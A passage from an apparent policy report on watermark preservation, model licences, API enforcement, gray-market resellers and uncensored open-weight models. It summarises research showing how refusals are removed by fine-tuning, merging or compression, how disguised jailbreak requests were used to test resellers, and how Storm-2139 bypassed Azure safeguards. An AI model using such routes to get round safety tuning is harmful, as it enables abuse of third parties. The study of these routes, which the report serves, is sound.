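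The evidence is thin, though, because only four of the 17 files carried SynthID, and some platforms restrict downloads, so the researchers could have checked at most nine copies of those files. Each copy had also been through only one platform's ordinary processing. The test shows that a watermark can survive one upload, but not whether it would survive several uploads, a heavy crop or a deliberate attempt to destroy it.

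Even if a watermark survives, a platform has to check for it before it can use it to label a file. TikTok did not label images from OpenAI and Runway that carried both SynthID watermarks and C2PA data, but every platform labelled every file from Google's Gemini, which also carried both. TikTok therefore probably wasn't checking for SynthID and recognised Gemini's files some other way.

The public has to rely on whatever detectors the generators' owners provide. In August 2026, shortly after California and the EU began requiring ways of detecting AI content, Indicator and WITNESS looked for these tools at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

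A faulty detection tool can give a wrong answer even when the watermark is good. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Google's Gemini, which the public can ask to check for SynthID, mixed up results within a single chat. Google fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm the fix. Ordinary users could hardly have noticed the error because they had no second detector to check against.

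The number of separate detectors is a bigger obstacle. Someone who finds a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's model made it, so they may have to try a dozen tools, and even if none of them detects a watermark, the picture may still be AI-generated. OpenAI's adoption of SynthID helps, because one technology now covers two of the largest generators. Google said in May 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content, according to the trade publication PPC Land. If Google let other platforms check every upload for SynthID automatically, they could label a large share of AI pictures that had lost their metadata. This would make up for most accidental stripping, but it wouldn't help identify pictures from models that add no watermark.

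### Promises made in 2024

Meta announced in February 2024 that it would label AI content, and LinkedIn, TikTok and Google made similar promises later that year. By October 2025 platforms were labelling about a third of Indicator's posts. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator after the March audit that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

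For labels, his verdict now looks too harsh. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok had responded to the October audit by calling labelling a work in progress, and the later results support that description. Four of the five platforms improved by March 2026, before the new laws in California and the EU applied, and Instagram had improved greatly by September. But the companies knew those laws were coming, so their progress may owe as much to the deadlines as to goodwill, and the audits can't distinguish between these causes.

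Harris's criticism applies better to preserving marks. TikTok took more than a year to honour even part of its promise about downloads. Most of the other commitments concerned what viewers would see on the platform, so a company could fulfil them completely and still strip the marks from every file. This may explain why labelling has advanced so much further than preservation. Users and journalists can see a label, while a preserved mark mainly benefits other companies' users.

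Outsiders also find it hard to check whether companies keep their promises. The EU maintains a public database of platforms' moderation decisions, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to search it for AI labels. The data platforms offer researchers also omits the labels, so the team had to collect posts with automated browsers. A regulator can more easily check whether a platform keeps marks by uploading a marked file, downloading it and running a verifier. From January, California's Attorney General will have a reason to do so.

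## Whether licence and access terms hold downstream

Anyone can check whether a licence reached the next recipient by looking for its text among the files. Researchers have checked thousands of AI models and the software that uses them, and the terms were usually missing. It is less clear whether the terms would have bound anyone had they been included. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can avoid much of this uncertainty by closing a customer's account, but by 2026 resellers were finding plenty of buyers for access that developers had refused to sell.

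### Restrictions dropped between model and app

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 140,000 software projects. They report that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms. They measured this as follows:

1. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned one of them by name.
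2. They analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models.
3. They scanned each project for licences and sorted these into categories, such as permissive (MIT and Apache), non-commercial, and machine-learning licences, which often restrict how people use a model.
4. They compared each model's licence with the project's, using a table of which pairs are compatible.

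Of 362,424 links between a model and a project where both licences were known, 128,568 (35.5%) were counted as violations. This rate describes popular models in public Python code, not all 1.6 million models. In 85% of the violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one. Of the projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence, only 0.4% kept a licence of that type.

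The result depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Jewitt and his co-authors treated a permissive licence on the project as incompatible with a machine-learning licence on the model, because machine-learning licences commonly require an app to include the original terms. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility table, which predates these licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. Most of the gap comes from that pairing, without which their own method would give about 5.3%.

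A project that loads a model by name typically contains no copy of it. The program fetches the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it, so an MIT licence on the project applies only to the programmer's own code. The researchers are right that a table designed for ordinary software misses flow-down clauses, and OpenRAIL does require a programmer who offers the app as a hosted service to pass on the restrictions. But the programmer could do that in the service's terms of use, which a scan of GitHub wouldn't find. The 35.5% figure is better evidence that people who look at an app's code rarely learn of the model's restrictions than that a third of these projects broke a licence.

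A fine-tuner who uploads modified weights has clearly distributed the model, so licence changes between a model and its derivative are stronger evidence of a breach. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined these changes across about two million models. The licences can be ordered so that 84% of the changes run in the same direction, mostly from commercial and restrictive licences towards permissive and share-alike ones. For example, a fine-tuner who replaces Google's older Gemma terms with an Apache label tells the next person that everything is allowed.

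Most of these developers are probably not hiding anything. Jewitt and his co-authors calculated that developers could fix 86.4% of the violations in apps by choosing a different licence for the app. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (2024), Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues note that developers often give licence compliance a low priority, partly because enforcement is limited.

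### Licences with a label but no text

A year later, some of the same researchers studied models that were supposed to be simple to reuse. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) assembled 124,278 supply chains, each consisting of a training dataset, a model and an app. They selected the chains in which all three were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These chains contained 4,077 models.

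All three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. The researchers counted the text as present if their scanner matched at least 90% of it. Only 171 models passed, so 95.8% lacked the text, while 91.9% of the apps had it. The scan could have missed text in oddly named files, but a check against full scans suggested that it found about 94% of the licence text present.

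This is partly because the two sites work differently. GitHub users have long put a licence file in the main folder, usually out of habit. On Hugging Face, an uploader enters the licence's name in the settings of the model's description page, and the site shows that name even if the licence text is missing.

Missing licence text does much less harm than relicensing. If a model has an Apache label but no licence file, a user can find the standard text online in a minute and learn that they may use the model for anything. An Apache label on a modified Gemma model, however, offers users a permission that Google never gave. The researchers argue that missing text still creates a legal risk, since a person who can't meet the licence's conditions may have no valid permission. But that risk concerns copyright, and the 95.8% figure is very weak evidence about harmful uses.

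Missing licence text matters more when the licence restricts use, because the label "OpenRAIL" doesn't list the 13 forbidden uses. The audit checked 2,104 links to apps from the few models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice. The app kept the model's notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%. Developers so rarely kept a line naming the copyright holder that few seem likely to pass on a page of prohibitions.

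### From MiniLM to 907 apps

One chain in the 2026 audit includes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search text by meaning. Its makers fine-tuned it from a compact version of Microsoft's MiniLM. Jewitt and colleagues found 907 apps that depend on the model, which has 3,737 likes. It is labelled Apache 2.0, but they found no full licence text with it.

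If the developer of one of these apps wants to ship the model with the product and follow the rules, they can download the missing licence text. But they may not be able to tell whose copyright notice to keep, since about 95% of the audited models name no copyright holder. Google's BERT, one of the best-known language models, includes the licence text but doesn't name a holder either. The developer will probably just put an MIT licence on the app, which tells users nothing about where the model came from.

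No safeguard is lost here. But if the original model had an OpenRAIL licence and everyone behaved the same way, the app's users would not know that the licence forbade some uses.

### Whether the terms bind anyone

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) sets out the legal doubts about these licences under American law. A licence normally works because copying someone's work without permission is illegal, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission. Henderson and Lemley think that probably nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, in which case people don't need permission to copy them. An automated process produces the weights, while US copyright requires a human author, and the weights are arguably functional, more like a procedure than a text.

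A developer could reply that people's choices of training data, method and fine-tuning examples are creative enough for copyright, or that the weights contain a protected collection of training data. AI companies would find the second argument awkward because they tend to argue, when sued by authors and publishers, that models rarely or never store such data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

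Even if copyright protects model weights, it may not cover restrictions on their use. American courts distinguish conditions connected to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution, from other promises, which the owner can enforce only as a contract. A duty to include the licence with every copy concerns distribution, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a federal appeals court treated an open-source licence's terms as copyright conditions. A ban on using the model to give medical advice concerns what someone does with a copy they already have, so it may be enforceable only as a contract. Developers may therefore find it easier to enforce a flow-down clause than the restrictions it is meant to pass on.

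Contract law doesn't depend on copyright, but a contract binds only the people who made it. Someone who clicks "accept" before downloading a model has probably agreed to its terms, but someone who gets the same weights from a second site, where the uploader left out the licence, probably hasn't. OpenRAIL's flow-down clause is meant to solve this by requiring people who redistribute a model to pass the terms on, but the audits suggest that few do.

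Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley expect this and related doctrines to make terms against building competing models the hardest to enforce. A ban on harassment is more likely to be enforced because it doesn't restrict copying.

Damages are also hard to establish. Suppose someone uses a free image model to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. The classmate has been harmed but has no contract with the user or the developer. The developer may have a contract with the user but has lost no money, because it gave the model away. It could ask a court to order the user to stop, but it would first have to find them. Losses are easier to measure when someone breaks a commercial term. If a cloud company resold Kimi K3 without the separate agreement that its licence requires, Moonshot could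 cite the payments it should have received as its loss.

Some developers publish a usage policy alongside an Apache licence, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that the licence leaves no legal room for such a policy, because it grants broad rights unconditionally and lists all the conditions for redistribution. If that is right, OpenAI's policy does not legally bind users of gpt-oss.

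### Takedowns and lawsuits so far

In the best-known attempt to enforce rights over model weights, Meta sent copyright takedown notices in March 2023 to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up once copies had spread across the internet and recipients began to contest the notices. No court decided whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. The notices also concerned only access to the model, not its use.

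In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, despite obvious opportunities. Almost all the Stable Diffusion licences prohibited making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people used the model to do so. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, brought a lawsuit against websites that offered such images. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) also describes the terms as untested in court, and no developer appears to have won a judgment on them since.

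The lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that the clauses are useless, because they may have deterred companies from building some products, and nobody can count those. Henderson and Lemley reply that the developers include some of the world's largest companies, which can afford to sue, so their reluctance probably reflects doubts about winning. That argument is persuasive for restrictions that developers publicly describe as important to safety, but less so for the many licences written by small research groups, which couldn't pay for a lawsuit even if they were sure of the law.

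Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict them directly. They warned policymakers against relying on untested licence terms. California's original AI Transparency Act relied on such terms by requiring developers to impose marking duties by contract. The Act's 2026 amendments put more of the duty on the licensee by statute, which avoids most of the doubts about licence terms. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that responsible-AI licences should complement broader oversight and can't replace it.

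### Suspended developers

Even without a flow-down clause, API terms can reach everyone who builds on a model. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of the GitHub projects that used a commercial API had permissive licences, which don't state the API's rules. But anyone who copies such a project usually needs their own API key and has to accept the provider's terms to get one, and the provider can then withdraw the key.

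OpenAI has publicly cut off customers' access. In January 2024 it banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate. In November 2025 it suspended FoloToy, a Singaporean company whose talking teddy bear, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o. Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, had found that the bear would explain how to find and light matches and discuss sexual topics in detail. Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that FoloToy then suspended sales of all its products and promised a safety audit.

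No licensor of downloaded weights could have acted so fast. But OpenAI acted only after PIRG had published its findings, although Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes it as saying that it monitors developers' compliance with its rules on minors. The suspension enforced OpenAI's terms, but FoloToy found another supplier. According to AFP, FoloToy soon said on its website that Kumma ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

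PIRG later tested how easily a new developer could get access. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for children. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Suspension is a weak penalty if a developer can open another account that easily.

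### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, who had never been legitimate customers, in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Some members made tools to bypass the safeguards, others sold access with those tools, and buyers generated sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

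The court's temporary restraining order and preliminary injunction let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. Members of the group began to blame one another, and some published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. No final judgment appears to have followed.

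Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent, but that is hard to verify from one group's reactions. The case does show why hosted models are easier to protect in court. Microsoft could complain that people had used other customers' credentials on its computers, and it didn't need to prove that anyone owned the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubted that US computer-fraud law would help much against people who merely break terms of use, but entering someone else's account is a far more conventional legal violation.

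### The resale market in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell access to their models in China, but resellers there do. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the trade had expanded rapidly. Its size is uncertain. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) gives a different figure, "over 10,800", in its summary.

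The resellers are API wrappers that the developer never approved, and they hide their customers from it. If a buyer's requests look suspicious, the reseller may therefore lose an account while the buyer keeps access.

Buyers can't be sure what they are getting either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language-model APIs, 21 had used at least one such reseller. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

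Zhang and his co-authors tested three popular resellers that all claimed to offer the same eight models. They sent chosen questions to each of the 24 services and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. In 11 cases (45.8%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked like a small open-weight model from China. The method was 96% accurate in tests on services the researchers had set up themselves.

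Fraud may not explain all 11 mismatches. In four of them, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller wouldn't substitute to save money. But some services were worse than the official ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

Resale had an inconsistent effect on refusals. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety tuning, and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. On one such test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so the official service gave more harmful answers, possibly because the resellers were serving a weaker model that couldn't follow the disguised requests. On another test, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 against the official 0.02, which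 is double but still very low. Resale therefore doesn't reliably remove refusals, but nobody can say which developer's refusals the buyer is getting, and safety researchers who use these services may publish results about the wrong model.

凤凰网's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned in June of resellers that pass off weaker models as premium ones, sell users' data to AI companies for training, or plant malicious code. A reseller in Shanghai wrote in a closure notice that police had detained the operator for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. At least one competitor then shut down in a hurry, and suppliers began to demand business licences. This suggests that resellers fear arrest more than losing an account. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the US government also has the means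 to act against resellers.

### Closing an account and recalling a model

The two kinds of developer have very different remedies when someone breaks their terms.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a breach | The developer can monitor requests, though resale hides who sent them | The developer relies on complaints and public evidence |
| Stopping it | Close the account | Send a takedown notice to a host, or ask a court for an order |
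| Legal basis | A contract with the customer, or unauthorised access if someone used another person's credentials | A copyright that may not exist, or a contract that later recipients may never have made |
| What the offender still has | Past outputs, but no working model | A working copy |
| Easiest next step for the offender | Open a new account, find a reseller or switch to a rival | Carry on |

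Meta can demand that a user delete Llama, but it can't see whether the user has done so. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, from using GPT-4o without FoloToy's cooperation.

How much a closed account hurts depends on what it costs to replace. If a reseller earns *e* a day from an account that costs *c* to set up, and the developer closes it after *T* days, the business is worth running while

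e × T > c.

If an account earns $5 a day and costs $20 to replace, the developer has to close it within four days to make resale unprofitable. Better monitoring shortens the time to closure, *T*, and stricter checks at sign-up raise the replacement cost, *c*. The weak checks that PIRG found therefore undermine the main advantage of hosted models, and developers could improve them without any new law. Some of the burden would fall on honest customers, who would have to explain their plans and perhaps prove who they are.

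Stricter checks would also send some people elsewhere. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who can no longer get a hosted model from a reseller can still download an open one, and its developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

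## How often safety tuning is removed, and what follows

Someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves, because other people have already published thousands. The most recent detailed count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face. At least 1,055 producers published them between January 2024 and early March 2026. Redistributors turned these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

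These figures don't include accidental losses of safety tuning, since a fine-tuner who doesn't know a model's refusals have weakened has no reason to label it uncensored.

### How 10a Labs found the models

10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, that people use to advertise models that don't refuse requests. It also collected everything uploaded by 15 prolific producers. Together these gave 17,727 repositories, the pages where Hugging Face stores model files. GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of them as false positives and sorted the rest into original uncensored models, compressed copies, merges of several models and malicious datasets.

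The company admits that nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgment, so the error rate is unknown. If, for illustration, one in ten of the "originals" still had its refusals, the true figure would be about 3,100. The search could also have missed models, because it didn't cover other hosts or private collections, and a keyword search can't find models whose makers didn't mention the change.

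Some producers have far more influence than others. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Most producers (61%) published a single model. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after new software automated the work in November 2025.

### Why three counts disagree

Two earlier studies also searched Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 models. Many of the same models probably appear in all three studies, so the totals can't be added.

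| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Early March 2026 | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Total | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges | 8,608 repositories, copies included | 11,598 models, of which 8,647 are compressed copies |
| Method | Keywords, then GPT-5 | Keywords, then fixed rules | Keywords, then software that judges a model partly by the models and data it came from |
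| What counts | Models whose refusals somebody deliberately removed | Models with labels such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | Any model without effective safeguards |

Sokhansanj's keyword "roleplay" can pick up models for interactive fiction whose makers did not change the models' refusals. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safety tuning. The most popular model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an original release by the French developer Mistral. No intermediary removed safety tuning from it, so a duty to preserve that tuning wouldn't apply.

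The totals are closer without the compressed copies. Lin and colleagues count about 2,950 models, and 10a Labs counts about 4,000, including merges, as of eight months later. The totals without compressed copies are a better guide to how often people remove refusals, while the full totals show how many files a model host would have to deal with.

Both earlier studies also tested whether the models' labels were accurate. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs gives 74.1% for the modified models, citing the preprint, also titled *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025).) Lin and colleagues used different requests and found 69% compliance for 84 uncensored models, against 23% for 22 ordinary ones. So the labels are broadly accurate, although many uncensored models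 still refuse some requests. Compliance isn't always dangerous, since some of Sokhansanj's requests tested Chinese rules on social stability.

### Apps built on uncensored models

10a Labs then searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It called the other 75% "ambiguous" and classed none as harmless, even though 16% of all the applications were tools for processing documents.

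Lin and colleagues reviewed a smaller set of 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. They thought most of the others had benign purposes. The two studies covered different periods and defined malice differently, so both percentages could be right, but the 25% figure alone is too uncertain to justify a law. Most of the applications also seem to have few users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark).

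Websites may reach more people. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half of the 52 used a model whose licence forbade commercial use, which is further evidence that licence terms do little to restrain this market. A website that charges its users has an operator and a payment processor, so regulators can find it more easily than an anonymous fine-tuner.

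### Venice.ai's commissioned model

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others that are openly uncensored. According to 10a Labs, the company commissioned the developer Eric Hartford to produce an uncensored version of a Mistral model. That version reportedly refused only 2.2% of requests.

Redistributors on Hugging Face then made 73 copies of the model, about 30 times the average for an uncensored model. On GitHub, 77 projects use either the model or Venice's API. At least one imitates WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

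Venice can cut off its API customers, but not the people who run the 73 copies. A law could have restricted the company before publication, for example by requiring it to keep the modified weights on its own servers. Novelists and security researchers could still have paid for access. But few uncensored models come from companies, so such a rule would stop some unusually popular releases without affecting hobbyists' models.

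### Refusals lost by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, and found that it then complied with more harmful requests. In *SafeTune* (2026), Seth, Sadhu and colleagues credit Qi's team with discovering this effect and measure it in four small open-weight models. They briefly trained each model on harmless data and compared its refusal rate, averaged over seven tests, with the original model's. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases.

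| Subject of the training data | Models tested | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to −5.6 |
| Medicine | 2 | −15.7 and −23.8 |
| Law | 2 | −28.4 and −35.9 |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Programming | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 |

The programming data barely affected one of Alibaba's Qwen models but cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. Because the same data can affect models so differently, a regulator can't list "safe" subjects for fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues ran each case only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

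A little fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had refused every request in a test of harmful prompts complied with more than half after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety tuning.

A fine-tuner who checks a model only on the task it was fine-tuned for may also miss a decline in safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a multilingual model that became better at summarising news after fine-tuning, while its measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points.

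Released models may be safer than these experiments suggest. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the study found no significant difference overall. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every fine-tuned model is less safe.

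The effects of *merging*, which combines the weights of several models, are harder to predict. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that individually harmless models can combine into one with unexpected vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues tested a merged model that complied with 58% of harmful requests, between the rates of its two source models (85% and 47%). Some researchers use merging to restore refusals after fine-tuning, but *SafeMERGE* (2025) found that one of the three merging strategies it compared sometimes made models more harmful.

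Compression affects the most people, because chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while writing quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used one of two popular formats. On one of the study's measures, milder compression never changed the refusal rate by more than about three points.

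Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its refusals, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at telling the two apart. A compressed Qwen model, by contrast, was more likely than the original to continue complying with a harmful request once it had begun. Random changes of the same size to the weights had almost no effect on average, so the outcome depends on how the compression rounds the numbers. Kaya concludes that people need to compare each compressed copy with its original.

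The choice of model can affect refusal rates more than compression does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), compression lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. Before compression, the five models in the study refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of these requests. A duty to preserve safety tuning would still let a redistributor pass on the model that refused least, as long as its refusals didn't weaken.

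### What a careful fine-tuner can test and restore

Seth and colleagues argue that the fine-tuner is usually the best person to measure and repair damage to safety tuning, because the damage is in the new version, not the one the developer released. The basic check is to send the same requests to both versions. These should include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

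One test isn't enough to show whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. A medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of them on one standard test and 22.1% on another. The fine-tuner also needs to test with prompts specific to the product's use. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But it refused none of the prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, and 96% of its answers to them gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion.

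Some of the safety tuning lost in fine-tuning can be restored quickly. Seth and colleagues trained another model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adjusting its weights, with the original model as a reference, took less than five seconds and raised the rate to 72.0% with no loss of medical knowledge. A cruder adjustment left a model that refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and did much worse on medical questions. Fine-tuners therefore have to repeat the tests after a repair, and again after compression.

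Given these results, it seems reasonable to require a company that sells a fine-tuned model to test it and publish the findings. A duty to restore refusals completely would be much harder to meet, since the medical repair recovered only about half of what the training had removed. Complete restoration could also achieve very little. The loan model refused only 8.3% of the fair-lending prompts before any fine-tuning, and the repaired version returned to exactly that figure, so a lender would still need a safeguard that the original developer never built.

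### What uncensored models add to existing dangers

The harm that matters for policy is the harm people do with an uncensored model that they wouldn't otherwise have done. As a rough formula,

added harm = N × (pᵤ − pₐ) × h,

where *N* is the number of people who attempt something harmful, *pᵤ* is their chance of success with an uncensored model, *pₐ* is their chance with the best alternative, and *h* is the damage from each success. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud, and 30% would succeed with an uncensored model and 28% without one. The model adds 20 frauds, although people used it in 300. Counts of models and apps can't supply either percentage.

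People who want harmful help have several alternatives to an uncensored model. Unmodified open-weight models complied with about a fifth of the direct requests in the two studies that tested them. *Malla* (2024) found services for criminals that ran on hosted commercial models, including GPT-4. It also found that two older OpenAI models were better than two uncensored open-weight ones at writing malicious code and phishing messages. That comparison is now out of date. In May 2026, the American broadcaster NPR reported that open-weight models, which people can run unmonitored, were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

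Developers often publish a *base model*, the version before safety tuning, alongside the tuned one. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that blending tuned models with their base versions lowered scores for avoiding toxic text but barely changed scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, which stayed between 60% and 62% for one model. The paper concludes that such blends add no new risk, because anybody could already download the base model. This argument is persuasive about knowledge but less so about convenience, because base models are poor at following instructions, while an uncensored chatbot will answer a plain question. It also doesn't apply when a developer publishes only the tuned version.

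Some harms depend little on the knowledge a model provides. Lin and colleagues describe a sexual role-play site with over 14,000 active users that ran on two uncensored models. Journalists had reported that it offered prompts involving child sexual abuse, and some users kept finding ways around its rules after it began removing those prompts. A web search can't replace an interactive service of this kind. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, told NPR that he worried most about chatbots that cheerfully encourage someone to build a bomb. If he is right, uncensored models could increase *N*, the number of people who attempt something harmful, as well as their chance of success.

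Evidence of actual misuse is thin, and NPR calls it anecdotal. Its examples include someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant posts on three underground forums. These cases show that some people want to misuse the models, but not that the models made any crime possible. A better test would give three similar groups the same harmless stand-in task, with one using an uncensored model, one using an unmodified model, and one using only the web.

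### What a duty on redistributors could achieve

10a Labs calls redistributors the narrowest point in the supply of uncensored models. Regulators could deal more easily with three busy accounts than with more than a thousand producers, most of whom publish only one model. A simple duty would forbid redistributors to copy a model whose own page says its refusals were removed. They wouldn't have to test any models, which matters because one of the three accounts belongs to a student who has published more than 26,000, of which 10a Labs' data show only 364 as uncensored copies.

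If all three accounts had obeyed such a rule, about 3,960 copies would remain, or 1.1 for each original instead of 2.4. The rule would matter most for originals that only these accounts had copied, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many there are. Other people could also take over the work, since the three accounts dominate because of convenience rather than special ability, and compressing a model often takes a single command. Sokhansanj describes an account that had produced many of the most popular compressed models and then became less active, yet the number of uncensored models kept growing.

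Triangle104, the second largest of them, had made 936 copies, choosing models by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored". After 10a Labs collected its data, the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why. It says that copies persist elsewhere but didn't count them, so the case is weak evidence that removal fails. It does show that redistributors can identify uncensored models by their descriptions, so they could use the same descriptions to avoid copying them.

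It is also unclear how many people depend on compressed copies. Sokhansanj attributes 10.1% of downloads to models labelled as compressed, but 21.5% to a single account that specialises in compressing models, so the labels are probably incomplete. If the true share is near 10%, most downloads would come straight from the producers, and a duty on redistributors would not cover them.

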